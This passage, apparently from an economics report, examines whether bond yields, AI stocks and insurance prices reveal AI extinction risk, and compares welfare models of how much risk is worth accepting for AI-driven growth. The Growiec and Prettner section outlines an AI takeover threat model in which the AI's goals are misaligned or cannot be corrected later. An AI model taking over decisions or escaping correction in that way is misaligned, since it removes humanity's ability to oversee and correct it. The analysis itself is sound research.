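Officials choose the discount rate for public projects, but investors also set one when they trade long-term government bonds. If investors feared a catastrophe, that fear might show up in bond yields, the yearly returns that buyers earn by holding bonds until the borrower repays them. Extinction risk leaves the equity premium unchanged, but it should raise interest rates generally, because people who doubt that anyone will be alive in 30 years have little reason to lend money for 30 years.

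In a January 2023 online post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from low long-term interest rates that investors did not expect AI to transform or end the world soon.

### How expected extinction affects interest rates

As the previous section showed, a hazard rate of extinction, h, has the same effect as adding h to ρ. This applies to bonds too, because a bond is worthless if extinction comes before the borrower repays it. The Ramsey rule then becomes:

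real interest rate = ρ + h + γ × g

A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1 percent a year, so it should raise the real yield on a ten-year bond by about one percentage point. The same probability spread over 30 years has a third of the effect.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in a ten-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
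| 5 percent | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 percent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25 percent | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 percent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Rapid growth also raises interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now. If AI were certain to raise growth from 2 to 30 percent a year, real rates would rise from 3 to 31 percent under Chow and colleagues' assumptions that ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1.

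The effect is far smaller if investors give such growth only a 10 percent chance. With the same values, the ten-year yield would be 4 percent, whereas putting the average growth rate into the Ramsey rule would give 5.8 percent. Lenders almost ignore the explosive future because extra consumption would be worth so little to them then, just as they ignore a future in which they are dead. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth and a 10 percent chance of extinction therefore each add about one point to the yield.

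Survivable disasters lower interest rates instead, as in Barro's model. With γ = 2, a 10 percent chance of a disaster that halves consumption within ten years would lower the ten-year yield by 2.6 points. A 3.3 percent chance of such a disaster would cancel the effect of a 10 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 4, a 0.7 percent chance would be enough. Chow and colleagues accept that survivable disasters probably lower interest rates. This limits what low yields can show, since many people who think AI could cause extinction also think it could cause wars or economic collapse.

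### What the low yields of 2022 could rule out

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) needed evidence that interest rates rise with expected growth. Most earlier studies estimated real rates by taking ordinary bond yields and subtracting an inflation forecast based on past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. They also collected professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for inflation and growth in 89 countries, and used the price of insurance against government default to remove default risk from yields.

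They found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and that the two tended to change together. Higher ten-year real rates also preceded faster growth over the next ten years. They used surprises about the value of new patents to test whether growth expectations cause rates to change, and the results again supported the theory. This evidence is better than that in the earlier studies, but it comes from economies in which expected growth varied by a few percentage points, so it gives little guidance on growth of 30 percent.

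There is much less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found almost no studies of interest rates and extinction risk, so they looked at how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both examples suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. However, the effect of extinction risk on bond yields depends on whether investors believe in a danger that nobody has experienced and that can't be diagnosed like a disease.

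Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 percent in the autumn of 2021, and American 30-year bonds had a real yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. They thought investors were decisively rejecting the idea that it would arrive within ten years.

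That conclusion is convincing if it means that investors did not regard explosive growth or extinction as probable within ten years. It is much weaker if it means that they also rejected the 5 or 10 percent chances that AI researchers give in surveys. The American 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and rose to 1.6 percent by December, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. For fear of extinction to cause a rise of 1.6 points, the perceived chance of extinction within 30 years would have to go from zero to about 38 percent. A 10 percent chance would add only 0.4 points, which nobody could have noticed among the ordinary movements in yields.

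### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

One way to reduce this noise is to study the days when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked at major model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared US government bond yields 15 trading days before and after each release, starting before the release because some outsiders get early access to models. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates.

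Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. For bonds of ten years or longer, random dates produced an average change that large only 2 or 3 percent of the time. The individual movements were no bigger than usual, but more of them were downwards.

If the releases had made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely, one would expect the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "bliss" and "doom", and show that both affect bonds in the same way, since an extra dollar is worthless to someone who is dead or has unlimited wealth. In their model, the average release lowered the perceived yearly probability of bliss or doom by 0.13 percentage points, lowered expected growth, or did some of both.

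*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, an extended and retitled version of the study from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The releases came from four companies, not including DeepSeek. Many were close together, so the study uses a regression to separate their effects. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

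The statistical evidence is moderate. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 percent of the time with a window of 30 days. A different test, which does not assume that release dates are random, gives 8 and 15 percent for the same windows. The result does not depend on any single release, but dropping certain pairs or groups of three makes it statistically insignificant.

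Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus forecasts to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. Yields fell clearly for the 17 releases where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, but barely changed for the 13 where it moved later.

If a fall in the perceived chance of doom or bliss were the whole explanation, the annual probability would have dropped by 0.098 percentage points with each release, or 2.9 points over all 30. Investors would therefore have started with an annual probability of at least 2.9 percent, or about 26 percent over ten years. That is hard to believe when the ten-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6 percent. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are restrictive.

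They also found a more direct reason to doubt this explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should not affect the ratio of their prices. But ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases. Something else must have contributed, perhaps lower expected inflation.

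### Why good news about AI might lower yields

People may save more because they fear that AI will make their work less valuable. Caleb Maresca of New York University models this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6 to over 20 percent. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains may go to people who own risky assets while those who buy safe bonds become poorer. Bond buyers then want to save more even though the economy is growing rapidly.

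A desire to own capital before AI arrives can also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when AI takes over the work. Households accumulate capital to secure a larger share, which lowers the return that capital earns in production. But interest rates rise, because lenders want compensation for giving up the larger share they could have secured by buying capital. By contrast, if money could buy protection from an AI disaster, people would save more as a form of insurance, and yields would fall.

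Faster growth could also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the federal budget. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. (Elsewhere in the article they put the fall at 1 point.)

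One reason for doubt is that good AI news should also lower the price of insurance against an American default, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in that price around the releases.

The type of release may matter too. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates models that anyone can download from those that companies don't make available for download. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The difference might mean that investors care about who will profit from AI, but splitting an already small number of events leaves even fewer in each group.

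The releases are reasonable evidence that investors consider AI when they value assets unrelated to it, but poor evidence about extinction, because several mechanisms could lower yields while fear of extinction stayed the same or increased.

### Yields above 5 percent in 2026

Yields have risen since Chow and colleagues made their argument. In September 2026, the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which includes compensation for inflation, rose above 5 percent. If investors expected inflation of 2.5 percent, the real yield was about 2.5 percent, 0.9 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI alone caused the increase, the perceived chance of extinction or explosive growth within ten years would have risen by about 9 percentage points. If investors expected 3 percent inflation, the same calculation gives 4 points.

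Ordinary causes could easily account for a change of this size:

- **Inflation and energy.** Lenders want a higher yield when they expect prices to rise faster. More expensive energy can raise expected inflation and lead the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates high.
- **Government deficits.** A government that borrows more has to sell more bonds, and buyers may want a higher yield to hold them. They may also worry that inflation will reduce the debt's value.
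- **Borrowing for data centres.** Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with governments for the same savings. This is an effect of AI, but it comes from expected profits and not from fear of a catastrophe.

The economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to raise real interest rates for a considerable period, contrary to the conventional view that wealth and productivity lower them.

Comparing assets helps separate some of these causes. Higher expected inflation raises ordinary yields but should leave inflation-linked yields about the same, while a greater fear of extinction should raise both equally. A larger American deficit should affect American bonds most, while extinction would make every country's bonds worthless. Data-centre borrowing is harder to distinguish from fear of extinction, because it too could raise real yields around the world.

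Even if a rise in real yields clearly came from AI, it could mean that investors expect either great wealth or extinction, and a government would want to respond very differently to each. Stock prices could help distinguish the two, since extinction risk lowers them. But Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth can raise or lower stock prices, because it increases both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

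Some forms of growth may also leave interest rates unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth comes in different forms. Chow and colleagues discuss a related argument by the economist Philip Trammell. If growth keeps bringing new goods that people want, an extra dollar may remain valuable to them even when they are very rich, so they have no reason to save less. Yields would then respond to extinction risk but not to growth.

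### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects extinction can benefit by borrowing to spend now or by saving less, so yields could reflect that expectation despite the common objection that nobody can collect a winning bet on extinction. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky must repay 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This works like a 13-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent. A person might accept those terms because they expect extinction or just because they are impatient, and bond yields are ambiguous in the same way.

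Investors can also profit before a catastrophe if other investors become more worried. When the yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26 percent. An investor who had sold such bonds short, borrowing and selling them to buy back later, would gain from the fall. Chow and colleagues think that if markets are wrong about AI, this kind of bet on US government bonds could be worth more than $1 trillion.

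However, the short seller profits only if other people come to expect catastrophe before it happens. If yields fall before then, the short seller may run out of money. Few investors are rich enough to change the price of long-term government debt by themselves, especially when pension funds and central banks hold large amounts for reasons unrelated to AI.

As a rough guide, suppose that yields reflect the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If investors with a tenth of all wealth gave extinction a 50 percent chance within ten years and everyone else gave it no chance, the average would be 5 percent, and the ten-year yield would rise by half a percentage point. A minority could therefore be extremely worried without visibly affecting yields.

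### AI stocks as insurance against losing income

Investors who fear AI may buy shares in the companies that develop it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models AI stocks as insurance against a sudden advance that makes most households poorer. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and an AI system generated most of the paper. He says one of its propositions, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. That problem does not affect the stock prices below.

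In the main example, a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. With γ = 4, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to the household. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level at AI companies but by only 20 percent at other companies, so AI stocks pay the most when the household most needs money.

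Households cannot use them to insure themselves fully because founders and early investors privately own much of the AI capital. The table shows what Chen's households would pay for each dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | Price of AI stocks | Price of other stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0 percent | 10.4 dollars | 9.8 dollars |
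| 0.8 percent | 0 percent | 21.2 dollars | 12.3 dollars |
| 1 percent | 0 percent | 26.5 dollars | 13.3 dollars |
| 1 percent | 20 percent | 20.5 dollars | 12.0 dollars |

Extinction risk makes AI stocks less valuable as insurance against a singularity, because the payment is useless if nobody survives to receive it. With a 1 percent chance of a singularity, raising the share of singularities that end in extinction from zero to 20 percent lowers the price of AI stocks by almost a quarter. If every singularity caused extinction, both kinds of stock would cost about 8.6 dollars, compared with 9.5 dollars with no singularity risk.

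The second and fourth rows have almost the same prices. In both, the yearly chance of a singularity that people survive is 0.8 percent, but the fourth row also has a 0.2 percent chance of extinction. An economist looking only at stock prices could hardly tell whether investors feared extinction.

Chen notes that the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy American stock index, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This fits the model, but faster profit growth at technology companies could explain it just as well. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the S&P 500 or in the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia around the AI model releases they studied.

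### Why insurers cannot supply the missing price

The price of ordinary insurance could in principle give a more direct estimate of AI risk, at least for losses that people survive. But insurers normally set prices from a long record of similar claims, and no such record exists for severe AI accidents. They also rely on most customers not claiming at once, but many may do so if thousands of companies use the same AI model.

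Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, claims will average $100 million a year and will very rarely exceed $130 million. If one fault in a shared model would affect every customer, the average is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. The insurer would need access to $10 billion to cover that loss. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, this would cost $500 million a year. Premiums would then have to be six times the average claims, before other expenses.

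Insurers might charge a high price or refuse to sell because they could not estimate the chance of an accident or raise enough capital, so neither response would prove that they thought an accident likely. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full damage from a possible reactor accident. The US Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised government money for losses beyond the available private insurance. Nuclear operators could then buy policies, but the premiums did not include the cost of the worst accidents.

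## Models that trade AI-driven growth against extinction risk

Because bond yields, stock prices and insurance premiums do not show how much people would pay to avoid extinction, some economists model the choice directly. They assign values to consumption and survival, add an AI that would speed up growth but might kill everyone, and calculate the highest probability of extinction worth accepting. Their answers range from less than 1 percent to more than 90 percent. A few assumptions account for most of that range, and asset returns provide evidence about only some of them.

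### Jones's choice of when to switch AI off

Jones begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. In the model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. Jones considers two made-up levels of risk, 1 and 2 percent a year, for illustration.

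The choice depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones's figure for Americans is v = 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person. At a risk of 1 percent, running the AI for one more year means an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so the year is worth the risk. At a risk of 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and society should never switch the AI on. In general, society should run the AI until v equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

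Risk aversion, γ, determines when to stop but not whether to start. This is because v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further consumption. With a growth rate of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop when v has risen from 6 to 10.

| γ | Years the AI should run | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
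| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

Under logarithmic utility, it is therefore right to accept a one in three chance of ending humanity in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, so v rises by only 0.7 each time and takes a very long time to reach 10. At γ = 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption and reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent.

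These running times are probably too long, because Jones assumes in this first model that growth stops when the AI stops running. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets consumption keep growing by 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With utility very close to logarithmic, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total chance of extinction from 31 to 14 percent.

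### The largest risk worth taking

In Jones's second model, society makes a single decision instead of choosing how long to run the AI. It either adopts the AI permanently, facing a one-off chance of extinction, or never adopts it. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity.

| γ | Acceptable risk, 10 percent growth | Acceptable risk, infinite consumption |
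|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35 percent | 93 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because utility has a ceiling and 10 percent growth already brings people most of the way to it. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists assume a γ above 1.

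A simplified version of his calculation shows where the ceiling comes in. Set today's consumption at 1 and suppose that without AI it would stay there. Jones's utility function is a constant, ū, plus the curved function from the first section:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Death has a utility of zero. At today's consumption, c = 1, the slope of the function is 1, so if a year of life is worth v years of consumption, living at that level has a utility of v. The constant ū is therefore v + 1/(γ − 1). When γ is above 1, the curved term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so ū is also the upper limit on anyone's utility.

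Now let δ be the one-off chance of extinction. With unlimited consumption as the prize, the gamble is worth taking if

(1 − δ) × (v + 1/(γ − 1)) > v

which rearranges to

δ < 1 / (1 + v(γ − 1))

No amount of consumption can justify an extinction risk above this limit. With v = 6, the limit is 14 percent at γ = 2 and 7.7 percent at γ = 3. At γ = 4.3, which reproduces a 7 percent equity premium in Barro's model, the limit is 4.8 percent. The next table shows the limit when v is 3 or 12.

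| γ | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 percent | 25 percent | 14 percent |
| 2 | 25 percent | 14 percent | 7.7 percent |
| 3 | 14 percent | 7.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 4.3 | 9.2 percent | 4.8 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 6 | 6.3 percent | 3.2 percent | 1.6 percent |

v and γ − 1 enter the formula only as a product, so doubling v has the same effect as doubling γ − 1. An error in estimating the value of life therefore matters as much as an error in estimating risk aversion.

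These limits are higher than those in Jones's table because the simplified version leaves out ordinary growth. People who can expect to become richer without AI have less to gain from it. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 2 percent a year, after allowing for births and deaths. At that rate, if γ is 2, ordinary growth of 2 percent would by itself close half of the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, which lowers the limit from 14 to 7.1 percent. If γ is 3, it would close two-thirds of the gap, and the limit falls from 7.7 to 2.6 percent. If γ is 4.3, the limit falls from 4.8 to 1.1 percent.

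### Curvature and the value of being alive

Asset returns provide evidence about γ, the curvature of utility, but the constant ū, which sets the utility gap between being alive and being dead, has to be estimated from other evidence.

Adding 100 to an investor's utility in every situation in which she is alive raises the expected utility of every portfolio by the same amount, as long as her portfolio doesn't affect her chance of survival. It doesn't change how she ranks stocks and bonds or the premium she requires for holding stocks. Two investors with γ = 4 would therefore trade identically even if one had v = 6 and the other v = 60. But the first would accept a chance of extinction of up to 5.3 percent in return for unlimited consumption, and the second only 0.55 percent. A government that knew γ exactly would still need to know v to decide how much extinction risk to accept.

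Evidence about v has to come from choices that affect survival, such as what people pay for safer cars or demand for dangerous work. Combining an estimate of v from those choices with an estimate of γ from the stock market can produce strange results. In Jones's utility function there is a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. As a share of today's American consumption, it is

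(1 + v(γ − 1))^(−1/(γ − 1))

With v = 6, this is 14 percent at γ = 2, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 4.3 it is 40 percent, or about $16,000 a year. Most people in the world live on less than that, and it would be absurd to conclude that they are better off dead. A γ of 4.3 may describe how investors feel about losing a third or half of their consumption, but the same curve evidently does not apply to poverty or death.

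In this function, extinction is exactly as bad as a permanent fall in consumption to the level where life is no better than death. At γ = 2, that is a loss of 86 percent. Putting this loss into the first section's threshold for a loss that people survive, (1 − b)^(γ−1), gives 14 percent, the same as the limit for extinction. Jones's method therefore treats extinction as equivalent to a permanent economic loss, and v determines the size of that loss.

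Jones also points out that rich and poor people would disagree about how much AI risk to accept. At γ = 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year has v = 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 29 percent for unlimited consumption. Someone who consumes $80,000 has v = 13 and would accept up to 7.1 percent. A global average would hide this disagreement. People who bear the risk without sharing in the growth would have no reason to accept any risk.

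### When AI also lengthens lives

AI might cure diseases as well as raise incomes. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2 and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

Almost all of this increase comes from survival rather than consumption. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate cuts the total from 2 to 1.5 percent. This raises the value of a constant flow of wellbeing from 50 to 67 times its yearly amount. Society could then accept a 25 percent risk of extinction and be no worse off, before counting any growth, because three quarters of 67 is about 50. The ceiling on utility does not limit these gains, because an extra year of life is worth as much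 as any other year. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

In Jones's model, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but increases it if AI also lengthens lives. Jones cuts the discount rate for future wellbeing from 2 to 0.55 percent a year, assuming that AI makes consumption infinite. If the death rate stays the same, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, so giving more weight to future generations would justify taking a greater risk with their existence.

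This result depends on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and he counts the wellbeing of everyone in it. To address this dependence, he gives a second example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

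But both examples have more people alive at any one time. If births fell by as much as deaths, the population would stay on its original path, and the total that Jones's planner maximizes would not change. Longer lives would then justify no extra risk, and the limit would return to 4.9 percent at γ = 2 with 10 percent growth. People alive now would still gain a great deal from living longer. The strength of the medical argument therefore depends on whether the goal is to benefit existing people or to increase the total amount of life.

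### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so much less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method but reach a far more cautious conclusion. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They assume that growth accelerates dramatically only if such AI also takes over the most important decisions, because slow human managers and officials would otherwise hold growth back.

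In their account, an AI takeover can end in extinction in two ways. The AI's goals may conflict with human wellbeing from the beginning, or they may seem suitable at first and turn out badly later, when nobody can correct them. If p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the beginning, and p₄ the chance that people cannot correct it later, the total probability of doom is

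p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If each of the four chances is one half, the total is 19 percent. The welfare calculation then assumes the takeover happens and estimates how much risk would be worth accepting in exchange for the growth.

Their main case has γ = 1.5, a rate of time preference of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75 percent without one. Under these assumptions, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If the danger came 50 years after the takeover, the limit would rise to about 1.2 percent, because discounting reduces the weight of the later loss. Society should accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

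Growiec and Prettner's limit is no higher than Jones's, even though their lower γ and growth three times as fast would both be expected to raise it, because the value of being alive differs between the models. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level and set utility to zero at that level. Their utility function has no separate constant that could be adjusted to match what people pay for safety. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. If people now consume $40,000 a year, subsistence is about 85 cents a year, and life on anything above that counts as better than death.

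A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with Jones's six years and $250,000. Putting v = 430 and γ = 1.5 into the simplified formula gives a limit of 0.46 percent, close to their result. Putting v = 6 into their full calculation and keeping their other assumptions gives about 16 percent, nearly 60 times their published cutoff.

Their method also ties the value of life to γ, although the two are separate facts about people. With today's consumption fixed at 47,000 times subsistence, v is about 11 under logarithmic utility, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 increases the value of a year of life from $17 million to almost $2 billion. Much of the extreme sensitivity to risk aversion that they report comes from this implicit change in v.

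Growiec and Prettner don't derive their figure from the argument that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, though that argument may be right and could support a very high v. Their calculation already includes the lost wellbeing of future years. They caution that nobody knows how individual attitudes to risk relate to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

They also find that people who are certain to get transformative AI would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, even with logarithmic utility, which justifies more risk than their main case does. This sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds because consumption that grows by 30 percent a year rises eightfold in seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it for ever is like reaching each standard of living seven years late. The result does not imply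 that people today would give up seven-eighths of their income in an economy growing by 2 percent.

### Growing faster through a dangerous period

Jones, Growiec and Prettner all treat faster growth as something society gets by accepting more risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can make long-term survival more likely. A certain level of technology might be dangerous, perhaps because it lets small groups make deadly pathogens before anyone has good defences, while more advanced technology would be safer. In that case, progress may raise the hazard rate for a while, but a society that advances faster spends fewer years in danger.

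Stopping technological progress would not help in that situation. If technology stood still at a level with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and its chance of surviving longer would keep falling towards zero. In the model, a long future is possible only if the hazard rate eventually drops quickly enough for the total risk over time to be finite.

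Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect such a drop. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, as in Jones's model, so they are willing to give up a larger share of consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls as spending on safety catches up. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality rises and later falls as countries develop. The hazard rate falls fast enough for lasting survival only if γ is above 1. A high γ thus makes people less willing to risk extinction for growth and makes a rich society more willing to pay for protection.

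In their main example, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology would raise that chance modestly, by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years. If the jump itself carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of extinction, it would make long-term survival less likely.

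Their argument depends mainly on whether a jump carries such a risk. They distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. The table compares crossing a dangerous stage of technology in 20 years, at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, with crossing it in 10 years.

| Effect of doubling the speed on the hazard rate | Total risk in 20 years | Total risk in 10 years |
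|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent a year | 18 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Doubles to 2 percent a year | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| Quadruples to 4 percent a year | 18 percent | 33 percent |

The first row shows pure state risk, where moving faster helps. The middle row matches Jones's first model, in which each step forward carries a fixed risk however quickly people take it. The last row would apply if moving faster made each step more dangerous, for example because companies skipped safety tests.

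Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good safety policy can make acceleration helpful even when speed raises the hazard rate. They reason that some protections cover many dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory is doing risky experiments or ten are. They acknowledge that other precautions, such as safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy, do not work this way.

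Applying their result to AI requires care because it concerns an acceleration of technology in general, including protective technology. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. If AI companies develop more powerful systems faster than researchers learn to control them, that example describes AI better than the main model does. Their optimistic results also assume that governments balance safety against consumption correctly, and they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

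Trammell and Aschenbrenner's utility function has the same form as Growiec and Prettner's, and both papers use γ = 1.5 in their main examples. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's consumption so that a year of life is worth four years of consumption (v = 4), which puts consumption at about nine times the level where life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's cutoff would be about 21 percent if they used v = 4 instead of 430.

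### Bostrom and the people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a stronger case for accepting risk. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He argues that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is then more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Everyone alive today would otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, including when he discounts future years and assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

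Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If every year counts equally, they should accept any risk of immediate death below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a certain 40. If they discount their own future wellbeing at 1 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to 67 percent. At 3 percent a year it falls to 30 percent, because years beyond the first century or two have almost no weight. Economists who apply high discount rates to the distant future cannot also use undiscounted centuries of extra life as a reason to develop superintelligence quickly.

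This reasoning also treats a 30 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 30 percent of people, because each individual's risk is the same beforehand. Jones makes the same assumption in his model and notes that many people instinctively reject it, which could justify more conservative limits. Extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, a loss that a person-affecting view leaves out by design.

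Bostrom acknowledges that omission in his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimize existential risk but set this aside, and that a final judgment would depend on other factors too. One commenter replying online suggests treating the person-affecting view as one component of a broader ethical theory. The commenter also accepts that concern for one's children favours waiting and concern for one's parents favours speed.

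The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He also worries that politicians might take it literally as a guide to policy. His concern is reasonable, because a reader who remembers only how large the acceptable risks are would miss how much they depend on ignoring future generations.

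Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Taking the risk now may be better than never using AI but still worse than taking it a few years later, once researchers have made AI safer.

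For example, suppose the chance of extinction is 20 percent if developers deploy a system now, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a quarter each year. About 1 percent of the people alive today die every year, so if success would give them very long lives, they should wait only while another year lowers the risk by at least about one percentage point. They would wait six years, until the risk was 3.6 percent. A planner who counts future generations loses less by waiting, because people born later can also benefit. With γ = 2, v = 6, unlimited consumption if the system succeeds and a 1 percent discount rate for wellbeing, the planner would wait 13 years, until the risk was 0.5 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would wait nine years, until the risk was 1.5 percent.

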